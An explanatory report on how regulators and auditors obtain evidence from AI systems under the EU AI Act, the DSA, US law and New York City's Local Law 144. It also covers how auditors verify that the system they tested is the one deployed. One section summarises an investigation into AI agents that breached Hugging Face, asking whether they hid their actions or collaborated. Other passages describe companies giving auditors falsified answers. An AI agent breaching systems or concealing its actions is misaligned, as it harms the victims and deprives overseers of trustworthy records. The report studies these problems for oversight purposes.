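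The EU's AI Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the "provider" (here, the screening tool's vendor) and the organisation that uses it the "deployer" (the employer). Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems already on sale. The Act lists hiring tools among its high-risk uses (Annex III). Their vendors assess their own compliance before sale, so an authority may be the first outsider to see the evidence.

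The European Commission's current text of *Article 74* entitles the authority to "full access" to the vendor's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system. The vendor can provide this access remotely, for example through an interface. The authority may ask only for what is relevant and necessary to its task.

Logs are the records a system makes automatically while it runs, such as the time it scored an application. The Act requires a vendor to provide them on a reasoned request, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). If the tool runs on the employer's computers, the vendor may have no logs to give.

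Source code is harder to get. The authority must show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and that it has exhausted tests and checks based on the vendor's data and documents or found them insufficient. This restriction matters little to an authority that wants to know selection rates. It matters more if the vendor claims in its documentation that the tool ignores postcodes but test results suggest otherwise. The authority could then use those results to justify asking for the code.

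Article 74 doesn't mention the trained model's parameters, which an auditor needs for white-box tests. An authority could rely on the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019, which lets it demand technical information in any form, but a vendor would have some grounds to object. The same regulation lets authorities make unannounced inspections, buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. If a tool runs on the vendor's servers, though, buying it would mean opening a customer account, which gives only black-box access.

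### When the powers take effect

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying to hiring tools on August 2, 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved that date to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

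The right of access in Article 74 is in a different chapter from the high-risk rules, and that chapter has applied since August 2026. But until the high-risk rules apply, the Act doesn't require vendors to write the technical documentation or keep the logs, so an authority may find little to ask for.

Many older systems will stay outside the rules even after that. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. According to the amending law, one lawful sale before that date is enough to exempt every later copy of the same type and model. A vendor that sells its screening tool to one employer in November 2027 can therefore sell the unchanged design to hundreds more in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a welfare office's fraud model, must comply by August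 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Equality bodies and the AI Office

The people who know discrimination law best often work outside the market surveillance authority, for instance at a national equality body. The original AI Act let bodies that protect fundamental rights request a high-risk system's documentation themselves and inform the authority. Since the amendment, they ask the authority for the documentation, and it must give them what they need without undue delay, getting it from the vendor or employer if necessary.

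This adds a step and makes the equality body dependent on an office with other priorities. But the body can now ask for any information or documents created or maintained under the Act, and it keeps any powers it has under other laws to question companies directly. If the documents don't show whether somebody has broken the law, it can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes to the Act, shows that the authority must involve the equality body closely in the test, but the only deadline is "within a reasonable time".

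The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for some systems instead of a national authority. These include most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. The AI Office can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, which is broader than the list in Article 74. It can also order the company to preserve data and appoint outside auditors itself.

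The AI Office can request information by "simple request" or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, though it risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. If it answers a formal decision incompletely, the AI Office can fine it and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies. AI Office officials can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if somebody obstructs them. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures aren't arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

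### Online platforms and the researchers who study them

The Digital Services Act (DSA) already gives the Commission similar powers over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can demand information, inspect premises, and order companies to provide access to their databases and algorithms and explain how they work. In January 2025, it told X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system, preserve records of changes to the algorithms for the rest of the year, and give officials access to some of its technical interfaces.

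The Commission can't freely combine what it learns under the two laws. If the AI Office finds evidence of a DSA violation while examining the AI in a platform's feed, the amending regulation allows that evidence to be used in a DSA case only if the company agrees.

Article 40 of the DSA also gives outside researchers rights to request data, which the AI Act doesn't. Eligible researchers can ask a platform directly for data that anyone can see on it, such as public posts and their view counts. For internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that the data will be secure, and study risks to society in the EU or how platforms reduce them. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The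 platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. If it asks for changes, it must suggest another way to answer the research question, and the coordinator decides.

Detailed rules for internal data took effect only in October 2025, and enforcement has concentrated on public data. That same month, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently.

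A legal right to data doesn't guarantee access to usable data. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which companies repeatedly delayed promised data or did not provide required data, and others in which errors in the shared data undermined published research.

### Bank examiners and other American regulators

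US bank examiners can inspect a bank without suspecting wrongdoing. Federal law lets examiners of national banks make a "thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. Banks generally get an on-site examination every 12 or 18 months, and some large ones have examiners working there all year. An examiner who wants to know how a credit model treats one group of applicants can ask for the model's development records.

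The EEOC, the federal employment discrimination agency, can demand evidence only after a worker or one of its own commissioners files a charge, and the evidence must be relevant to that charge. If the employer refuses, the agency can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. But rejected applicants seldom know that a tool scored them, let alone how it scored everybody else, so the people best placed to file a charge often see no reason to.

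The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, needs a formal resolution authorising an investigation before it can compel evidence for a particular case. It can also order companies to file reports for a general study without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that offer AI chatbots. These reports contain the companies' answers to the FTC's questions, so they reveal much less than an examiner can see on site.

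Standing access is better for finding problems nobody has complained about, but its usefulness depends on what the regulator wants to find. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop examining for disparate impact, although they can still see the records that would show it.

### Reasons for refusing, and the replies

Companies resist giving auditors access mainly because of trade secrets and privacy, as Goyal and colleagues note. Neither is usually a good reason to refuse a regulator all access, though both can justify limits on how the regulator uses the evidence.

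A vendor may fear that a competitor will learn how its model works. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only strictly necessary data, to secure that data, and to delete it once it is no longer needed. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime. Outsiders can't check a finding that rests on secret evidence. An authority can partly address this by publishing its method and the number of people selected in each group, which reveal little about the model.

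Applicants' personal data may be harder for regulators to obtain in the EU. The amended AI Act now lets employers, as well as vendors, use data such as ethnic origin to check for bias, but they still may not share the data and must delete them afterwards. A market surveillance authority can argue that its right to full access overrides the ban on sharing, but this isn't explicit in the text. The duty to delete is a bigger problem for an auditor, because a vendor that complies may have nothing left to show. A vendor could keep the counts for each group and the code that produced them, so that an auditor could at least check the arithmetic.

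Where the data still exist, the auditor can work in a secure computing environment. The records stay on a protected computer, where the auditor can log in and run an analysis but can't download anything. Someone then checks the results before release, and would allow a table of selection rates but not a list of applicants. Article 40 requests can require this arrangement. One weakness is that a common privacy rule blocks results for fewer than ten people, which hides the same small groups that audits already tend to miss. Another is that if the company runs the computer, it can see what the auditor is looking for.

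A company may also argue that a hacker could steal any copy of its model. The simplest solution is to inspect the system at the company's premises. The AI Act does this for police and immigration authorities that develop their own high-risk systems. Their technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with security clearance can see it. Godinot and colleagues also describe cryptographic proofs that let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model or the data. These typically need the company's active cooperation and may take a lot of computing. Secure hardware is another option, but then the auditor has to trust its manufacturer.

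Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, is harder for regulators to overcome. An employer that expects a lawsuit can have its lawyers commission a bias test and then decline to disclose the results. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. A regulator that can't get the lawyers' report can therefore still ask for the applications and scores and run its own test. Bank examiners have an advantage too, since a bank can show them privileged material without losing the privilege against anyone else. In EU competition cases, the Court of Justice has held that the privilege doesn't cover communications with a company's in-house lawyers.

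Finally, the vendor may be abroad, and the AI Office can enter only premises located in the EU. But non-EU vendors of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU who keeps the documentation available. An authority that can't get the technical documentation can order the vendor to fix the omission. If the vendor doesn't, the authority can restrict sales or have the system withdrawn. This threat is strong only if the vendor has many European customers.

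Researchers and journalists without a legal right of access worry that the company will take action against them. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination with fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking such terms isn't a crime under the main US anti-hacking law. The company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research, but a test for discrimination may not count. The EU's AI Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report violations of it, which helps a vendor's employees more than outside testers.

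### When the employer owes the audit and the vendor has the data

New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for having their hiring tools audited. But an employer may never have received the scores of the applicants the tool rejected, and its contract may not entitle it to them. It can ask the vendor for the scores, but an employer with one vacancy a month has little power to insist, and the vendor may refuse, charge for the work or offer an audit based on other customers' applicants.

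The AI Act places most of its duties for a hiring tool on the vendor, but the employer knows whom it interviewed and hired. If the tool uses another company's general-purpose model, the vendor may not know how that model was trained either.

| Evidence | Who usually has it | How a market surveillance authority can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Who was interviewed and hired | Employer | Request to the employer |
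| Scores of rejected applicants | Whoever runs the tool | Request for logs to whoever controls them |
| Training data and internal tests | Vendor | Full access under Article 74 |
| Details of the underlying general-purpose model | Model's developer | Request through the AI Office |

For the last row, the authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

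Under the US Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hands certain services to an outside firm, federal regulators can examine that work as if the bank were doing it itself. A city that regulates hiring tools could similarly require vendors to answer auditors' requests as a condition of selling there. Without such a rule, employers need to negotiate access to the data before they sign a contract with a vendor. The contract should give the employer the scores and decisions for all its own applicants, and let an auditor or regulator request the rest from the vendor.

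### An investigation on the company's terms

In the inquiry after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, the company granted access voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition is too narrow to cover the breach. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

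METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the agreed terms for investigating AI agents involved in a security breach. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices. The terms covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also agreed not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

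The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for two days each time, after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they got nearly 1,200, selected by a broader search. METR reports that the extra visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly. Without them, the public report would have been based on the smaller selection.

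The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't retrieve any from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers as well. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running the same model had written some of them.

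OpenAI had the right to redact the published report, except for the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators kept the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text saying so, and they reported that it hadn't. They also disclosed that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about this, because their access wouldn't depend on an invitation.

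The AI Office might not have been able to demand the same material. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype not intended for release, and the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them a complete set of transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from a separate copy of the messages the agents had sent one another, then looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. A labour inspector could check a vendor's logs the same way, by collecting 100 rejection letters from applicants and counting how many of those applicants appear in the logs.

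## Is the system that was tested the system in use?

An audit finding applies to the system the auditor examined, but the company may be running a different one by the time a regulator reads the report. This is often unintentional, because companies frequently update models and change thresholds. But a company can also deliberately give the auditor different outputs from the ones its users get.

### Changes nobody meant to hide

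Suppose an auditor tests the screening tool while the threshold is 60 and finds an impact ratio of 0.93. In June the recruiters have more applications than they can read, so they raise the threshold to 70, and the ratio falls to 0.70. The audit report was accurate, but the tool now fails the four-fifths rule.

A new pool of applicants can have the same effect. The earlier tool passes 60% of people with warehouse experience and 20% of the rest. If three-quarters of group A and five-eighths of group B have experience, their pass rates are 50% and 45%. If the employer advertises in different places the next year and only three-eighths of the group B applicants have experience, group B's pass rate drops to 35%, although the model and the threshold have not changed since the audit.

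A study of Facebook during the 2020 US election shows how a change to the system can affect even a careful experiment. From September 24 to December 23, researchers gave a random group of users a feed in reverse chronological order and compared it with Facebook's algorithmic feed. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta, Facebook's owner, made 63 temporary changes to the algorithmic feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March.

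Random assignment couldn't correct for this, because the election affected both groups of users but the changes to the algorithm affected only one of the two feeds. The experiment may therefore have measured an emergency version of Facebook that the company later withdrew. How much of the 40.9% this explains is uncertain, because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and the periods only partly overlap. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect.

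The data can also be wrong while the system stays the same. The New York Times reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) that researchers had spent two years using data from Facebook on how people interacted with links before the company admitted a serious error. Facebook had accidentally left out about half of its US users, those with no detectable political leanings. According to Engadget, a transparency report that Facebook published in August 2021 led to the discovery of the error.

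The error in Facebook's data made the company look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data in an addendum to their study *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. Fake news accounted for 7% of clicks in the corrected data, compared with 10% in the faulty data, which had left out users who clicked on it less. Their main finding, that the dataset overstated the share of fake news on Facebook, still held. They could check this because they also had independent figures from Nielsen, an audience measurement firm.

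### When the company knows who is asking

Japanese regulators searched Meta's public advertising library to check how many scam advertisements the company was running. Internal documents that Reuters (2025) reviewed show that Meta identified the searches regulators were likely to make and removed the scams that those searches returned. One stated aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta's spokesperson replied that this was not misleading, because the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms. It did remove those advertisements, but the regulators were using the search results to judge all the advertisements it had not removed.

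An audit of a hiring tool is more fragile, because a few answers can decide the result. Suppose an auditor submits 400 applications, half from each group, to a tool whose selection rates differ by 15 percentage points, and the law allows a gap of 5. A dishonest company could pass by changing only 20 of the 400 answers. Godinot and colleagues, whose 2026 paper proposes a defence, calculate that two changed answers can hide a gap of one percentage point. An auditor who sees only the answers has little chance of noticing. The artificial auditors that Goyal, Cen and Ho tested had little success at spotting falsified outputs.

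### Checking against answers the auditor already has

The most direct way to check whether the tested system is the one in use is to include cases where the auditor already knows what the deployed system decided. For a hiring tool, the auditor could ask recent applicants for their applications and the decisions they received, then mix these applications in with the other test cases. If the tool rejected someone in March but passes the same application in the audit, the auditor can ask why the decisions differ.

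If the auditor already knows 20 of the 400 answers and the company alters 20 of the 400, the chance of catching at least one alteration is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the company alters only two, the chance is about 10%. The method therefore works best against large deceptions. It assumes that the company can't recognise the known cases, which is optimistic if the company keeps a list of past applicants. The auditor also has to find people willing to share their data.

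A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty either. The vendor may have updated the model since March, or the tool may give slightly different scores each time. Researchers have the same problem when they check whether a language model service runs the model it advertises. Providers choose how random the replies are and what hidden instructions precede the user's question, and they usually document neither. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an auditor who compares the service with a single reference copy will mistake these legitimate choices for a substituted model.

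In *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, Allen and Tucker (2025) discuss a new method for running experiments without the platform's cooperation. They also note that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings, including those from independent experiments.

### Knowing which answers are plausible

An auditor who has no past decisions to compare against may still know roughly what a competent system would answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor with a private set of cases whose correct outcomes are known. The auditor first decides how many errors a competent model might make on these cases, perhaps by training a few models. If a company's answers contain more errors than that, the auditor suspects the company of falsifying them, because falsified answers tend to be wrong more often.

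One paper proves that checking whether a company's answers are plausible cannot catch manipulation if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible. As long as some set of answers is both plausible and fair, the company can find it and submit it. Keeping the auditor's criteria secret can help, but it does not always work. If the correct outcomes in the auditor's own data show no gap between the groups, answers adjusted to look fair will also look plausible, and under the paper's assumptions the auditor never detects them.

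The defence also weakens when the task is hard. Suppose competent models get up to 80 of the 400 cases wrong, and this company's real model gets 60 wrong. The company can change at least 20 answers without exceeding the limit, which is as many as it needed above. In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues with US census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers raised the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four settings, where the task was to tell whether a person was smiling. Predicting who will be a good employee is much harder, so an auditor of hiring tools should expect that a company could still hide a gap even after many queries.

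### Hiding which answers count

An auditor could keep the company from knowing which answers matter to the audit. One way is to send queries one at a time from ordinary-looking accounts, but this is slow, and the site's terms may forbid it. Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the company cooperates but can't see what the auditor selects.

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases, say 2,000 applications, that resembles the people the tool is used on.
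2. The company runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the whole table. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but the company can't change them afterwards without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor chooses 400 cases at random and requests their answers in encrypted form. The company's computer combines each request with every entry in the table and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. Because the calculation uses the whole table, the company can't tell which entry the auditor wanted.
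4. The auditor computes the gap from the 400 answers and checks any known cases among them.

The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of 400 queries, which should make the method easier for companies to accept. The method is also fast. Retrieving one answer from a one-gibibyte table, far larger than a hiring audit would need, took about 0.12 seconds. The company has to label the extra cases but doesn't have to alter its model.

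Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers a company would have to change to hide half of its gap, and how often an auditor with 50 known cases would catch it doing so. They allowed for the company recognising one in five of the known cases.

| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Detected, ordinary | Detected, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
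| COMPAS criminal risk records, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Only part of the fourfold increase in changed answers improves detection. The number doubled once because the agreed set was twice the size of the audit sample. That doesn't raise the share of answers that are false, and detection with the known cases depends on that share. The number doubled again, this time improving detection, because a company that can't see the sample has to allow for bad luck in the draw, so in these calculations it removed the whole gap instead of half. A company willing to gamble could change fewer answers and be caught less often. In the hate speech data there was little to detect, since the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the posts.

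The method also can't show that the answers in the table came from the model in use, because the company knows all 2,000 cases and could answer them with another model. The known cases are the only protection against this, so an oblivious audit without them would be much weaker.

### Tying each decision to a version

A regulator can easily make innocent changes visible by requiring version identifiers. The vendor computes a digest of the model's file, which changes if even one parameter does. The tool then records the digest, the threshold and the time with every decision. An auditor who tested one version in March can check the log to see how many applicants a later version has scored. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms in a similar way. They point out that platforms register nothing, unlike researchers, who register their experiments in advance.

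Identifiers are reliable only if the company records them honestly. Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the company. The company publishes the digest of its model and supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. The proof lets anyone check that the model with that digest produced the answer from the given input, without seeing the parameters. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that such proofs still take a great deal of computation for large language models. They see more promise in secure hardware, a protected part of a chip that can certify which program it is running. It slows the model down less than the proofs do, but the provider has to install it.

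Proofs are easier to produce for small models. Godinot and colleagues cite proof systems for decision trees, which are built from simple yes-or-no questions, and one that checks fairness on the data a system receives while in use. The latter is more useful to a regulator, because a proof covers only the answer it comes with. If the company supplies proofs to the auditor but not to applicants, the applicants could still be getting answers from another model. A proof about the model also doesn't cover a threshold that the employer applies afterwards, so the company would have to commit to both the model and the threshold.

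Without such proofs, an outsider may be unable to tell two versions apart. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a language model's text from that of a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers can tell different companies' models apart with about 98% accuracy. Providers sometimes switch versions to cope with heavy demand, so a vendor that builds a hiring tool on such a service may not know which version scored an applicant.

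### What a limited number of queries can guarantee

An auditor can ask the same questions again a month later. If the answers differ, the system has changed. Theorists have studied how well this check works against a company that keeps its answers to the audited cases the same but may change any others.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that if a large model is flexible enough to reproduce any set of answers, no method of choosing queries protects against changes after the audit better than choosing them at random. This is because the model's answer for one applicant puts no limit on its answer for any other. In their experiments, more flexible types of model left more room for such changes.

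Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room remains. Let N be the number of people whose answers the company could change to widen the gap, B the number of cases the auditor checks, and s the size of the larger group. Then the company can always widen the gap by at least

(N − B)/s

if N is larger than B. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the tool selects 500 from group A and 350 from group B. The company could widen the gap by selecting the other 500 people in group A and rejecting the 350 it had selected in group B, so N is 850. If the auditor checks 400 of these 850 people, the gap can still grow by 45 percentage points, from 15 to 60. In practice the auditor doesn't know beforehand which cases matter. A random 400 of the 2,000 would include about 170 of them, leaving room for 68 points.

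These figures describe the worst case, in which the company can change any unchecked answer independently of the rest. That is harder with a real model, because changing a parameter affects many applicants at once. In tests of simple models on the COMPAS records, the company had very little room left to change the other answers once the auditor had checked about 50 cases. But a company can also change decisions without retraining its model, by adding a rule that overrides it for certain people, and then the worst case is closer to the truth.

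The proofs also cover only a single audit followed by repeats of the same questions. They don't apply if the auditor comes back with new applicants, because the company can't know which answers it will have to keep consistent.

### Should inspections be announced?

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues complain that current practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare. An announcement can cover the date of an inspection, its content, or only how much inspecting the regulator will do. The case for keeping the amount of inspection secret is weaker than the case for keeping the date or content secret.

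*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses audits of whether companies remove people's data from trained models on request. Thorough removal makes a model less accurate, so companies are tempted to do it badly. The regulator chooses how many tests to run. Each test costs money and has some chance of catching poor removal. The regulator values both compliance and its own budget, meaning fines minus the cost of testing. The paper compares a regulator that keeps the number of tests secret with one that announces it in advance.

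The regulator is provably always better off announcing a number and keeping to it than choosing one in secret. The company reacts only to the number it expects, so a secret number can't influence it, and the regulator ends up choosing whatever number brings in the most fines for the money. If the regulator announces the number, it can take the company's reaction into account when choosing it.

Announcing how many tests it will run can benefit a regulator without making companies obey the law more. A regulator that cares mostly about its budget announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret. The company then removes data less thoroughly, and the regulator gains from lower costs and more fines. Only a regulator that puts enough weight on compliance will announce more tests. A legislature that wants more testing should be wary of funding the regulator from the fines it collects.

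The proof also assumes that the regulator keeps its promise, though it could save money by skipping the tests once companies have complied. It covers only the number of tests, so it gives no reason to reveal when they will happen or which cases they will include. A labour inspectorate could announce that it will submit 1,000 test applications to every large vendor each year, publish the total afterwards to show that it did, and keep the dates and the applications secret.

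### Monitoring between yearly audits

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply every month, and the tool passes its January audit with selection rates of 50% for group A and 45% for group B. At the start of February the vendor retrains the model, and group B's rate falls to 35%. If nobody tests it again until the following January, the tool will have rejected about 1,100 more people from group B than the audited version would have. A monthly test with that many applicants has an 81% chance of detecting the violation at the end of February, after about 100 extra rejections, and a 96% chance by the end of March. Repeated tests need the corrections for false alarms described earlier, which delay detection somewhat.

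Monitoring also avoids much of the problem of companies giving auditors special answers, because it uses the decisions that real applicants received. To mislead the monitor, a company would have to change those decisions or falsify its records.

The yearly audit is still needed to check what monthly selection rates don't show, such as whether the model predicts the right thing. But if monitoring turns up a new model digest or a changed threshold, that is a reason to rerun the tests immediately instead of waiting for the January audit. If neither has changed and group B's selection rate has still fallen, the auditor should look at who is applying, and perhaps at where the employer has been advertising.

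## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring tools?

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision-making software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of its effects by Wright and colleagues. The city council passed it in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them in July 2023.

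### Which tools and jobs the law covers

An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants, or employees up for promotion, only if the tool has had an independent audit within the past year. The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, category, recommendation or ranking. It doesn't cover software that only transcribes an interview or converts a CV to text.

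The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines narrowly. The employer has to rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The employer in the running example rejects everyone who scores below 70 before a recruiter has read their application, so the law covers its tool. If it instead sent recruiters every application and told them to weight experience at 40%, the tool's score at 35% and references at 25%, the law would not cover the same tool. Recruiters with 1,000 applications to read might still open only those with high scores, and nobody outside the company would know.

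At a meeting with audit firms, DCWP said that the law applies to jobs located in the city, and to fully remote jobs if the employer's only office is there. If the employer also has offices elsewhere, whether the law covers a remote job depends on the facts.

At least ten business days before using a tool, employers must notify applicants who live in the city. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. An applicant who objects to the tool may have to apply for another job instead.

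### What an audit must contain

If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group scoring above the median for everyone in the sample. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so a gap that affects only Black women should show up. The law doesn't require figures on age, disability or pregnancy.

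The auditor must use records of real applicants if there are enough of them. The records can come from several employers that use the same tool. The employer must then publish a summary on its website, along with the date it started using the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each group. The employer can take the summary down six months after it last uses the tool.

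Local Law 144 sets no passing score. One of DCWP's worked examples is an audit of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of the 16 Hispanic men score above the median, but only three of the 12 Asian women do, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published these figures would comply with the law, but an employer that failed to commission an audit would break it even if its tool had a ratio of 0.95. Both must still obey the city's discrimination law, which a different agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces.

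The other worked example contains an arithmetic error. The tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants in the table for race, but 172 of 395 in the table that splits them by sex. Thirteen extra applicants can't account for 32 extra selections. The impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 with the first figures and 0.84 with the second. The example is fictional, but similar mistakes turned up in real audits.

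### Why most employers published nothing

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs was outside the law. Others may have emailed their notices, or posted the audit on a page the students didn't find. Some may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have kept a finished audit private to reduce their legal risk. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell which of the rest are violating the law, because that depends on facts only the employers have.

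Employers also have reasons not to publish audit results. The city's law sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring one. No federal agency had promised to protect employers from liability for what they published under the city's law.

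An employer that expects a low ratio therefore has more reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and publish nothing, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look better than they are.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law and studied the public comments on the draft rules. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the findings, industry lobbying shaped both the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out characteristics such as disability and age. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law was loose enough for an unscrupulous company to pick its most flattering figures.

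### What the published ratios show

Gerchick and colleagues spent about 18 months searching for audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of a tool and a type of job as one audit. Eleven audit firms produced them.

The search took hundreds of hours because DCWP kept no public register. Employers posted their audits in different formats and on different parts of their websites. Some replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same address, so the old results were lost unless someone had saved a copy. The researchers found audits from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The real compliance gap is smaller than the difference between these figures, since much of that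 software may fall outside the law.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can include many ratios. A complete audit has two ratios for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. Three of these are 1 by definition, because the group with the highest selection rate in each set is compared with itself. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would have at least one low ratio. Neither finding measures the share of tools that discriminate.

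All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected or gave high scores to a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance in small groups, like the groups of four people in DCWP's "culture fit" example.

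### Problems with the metric

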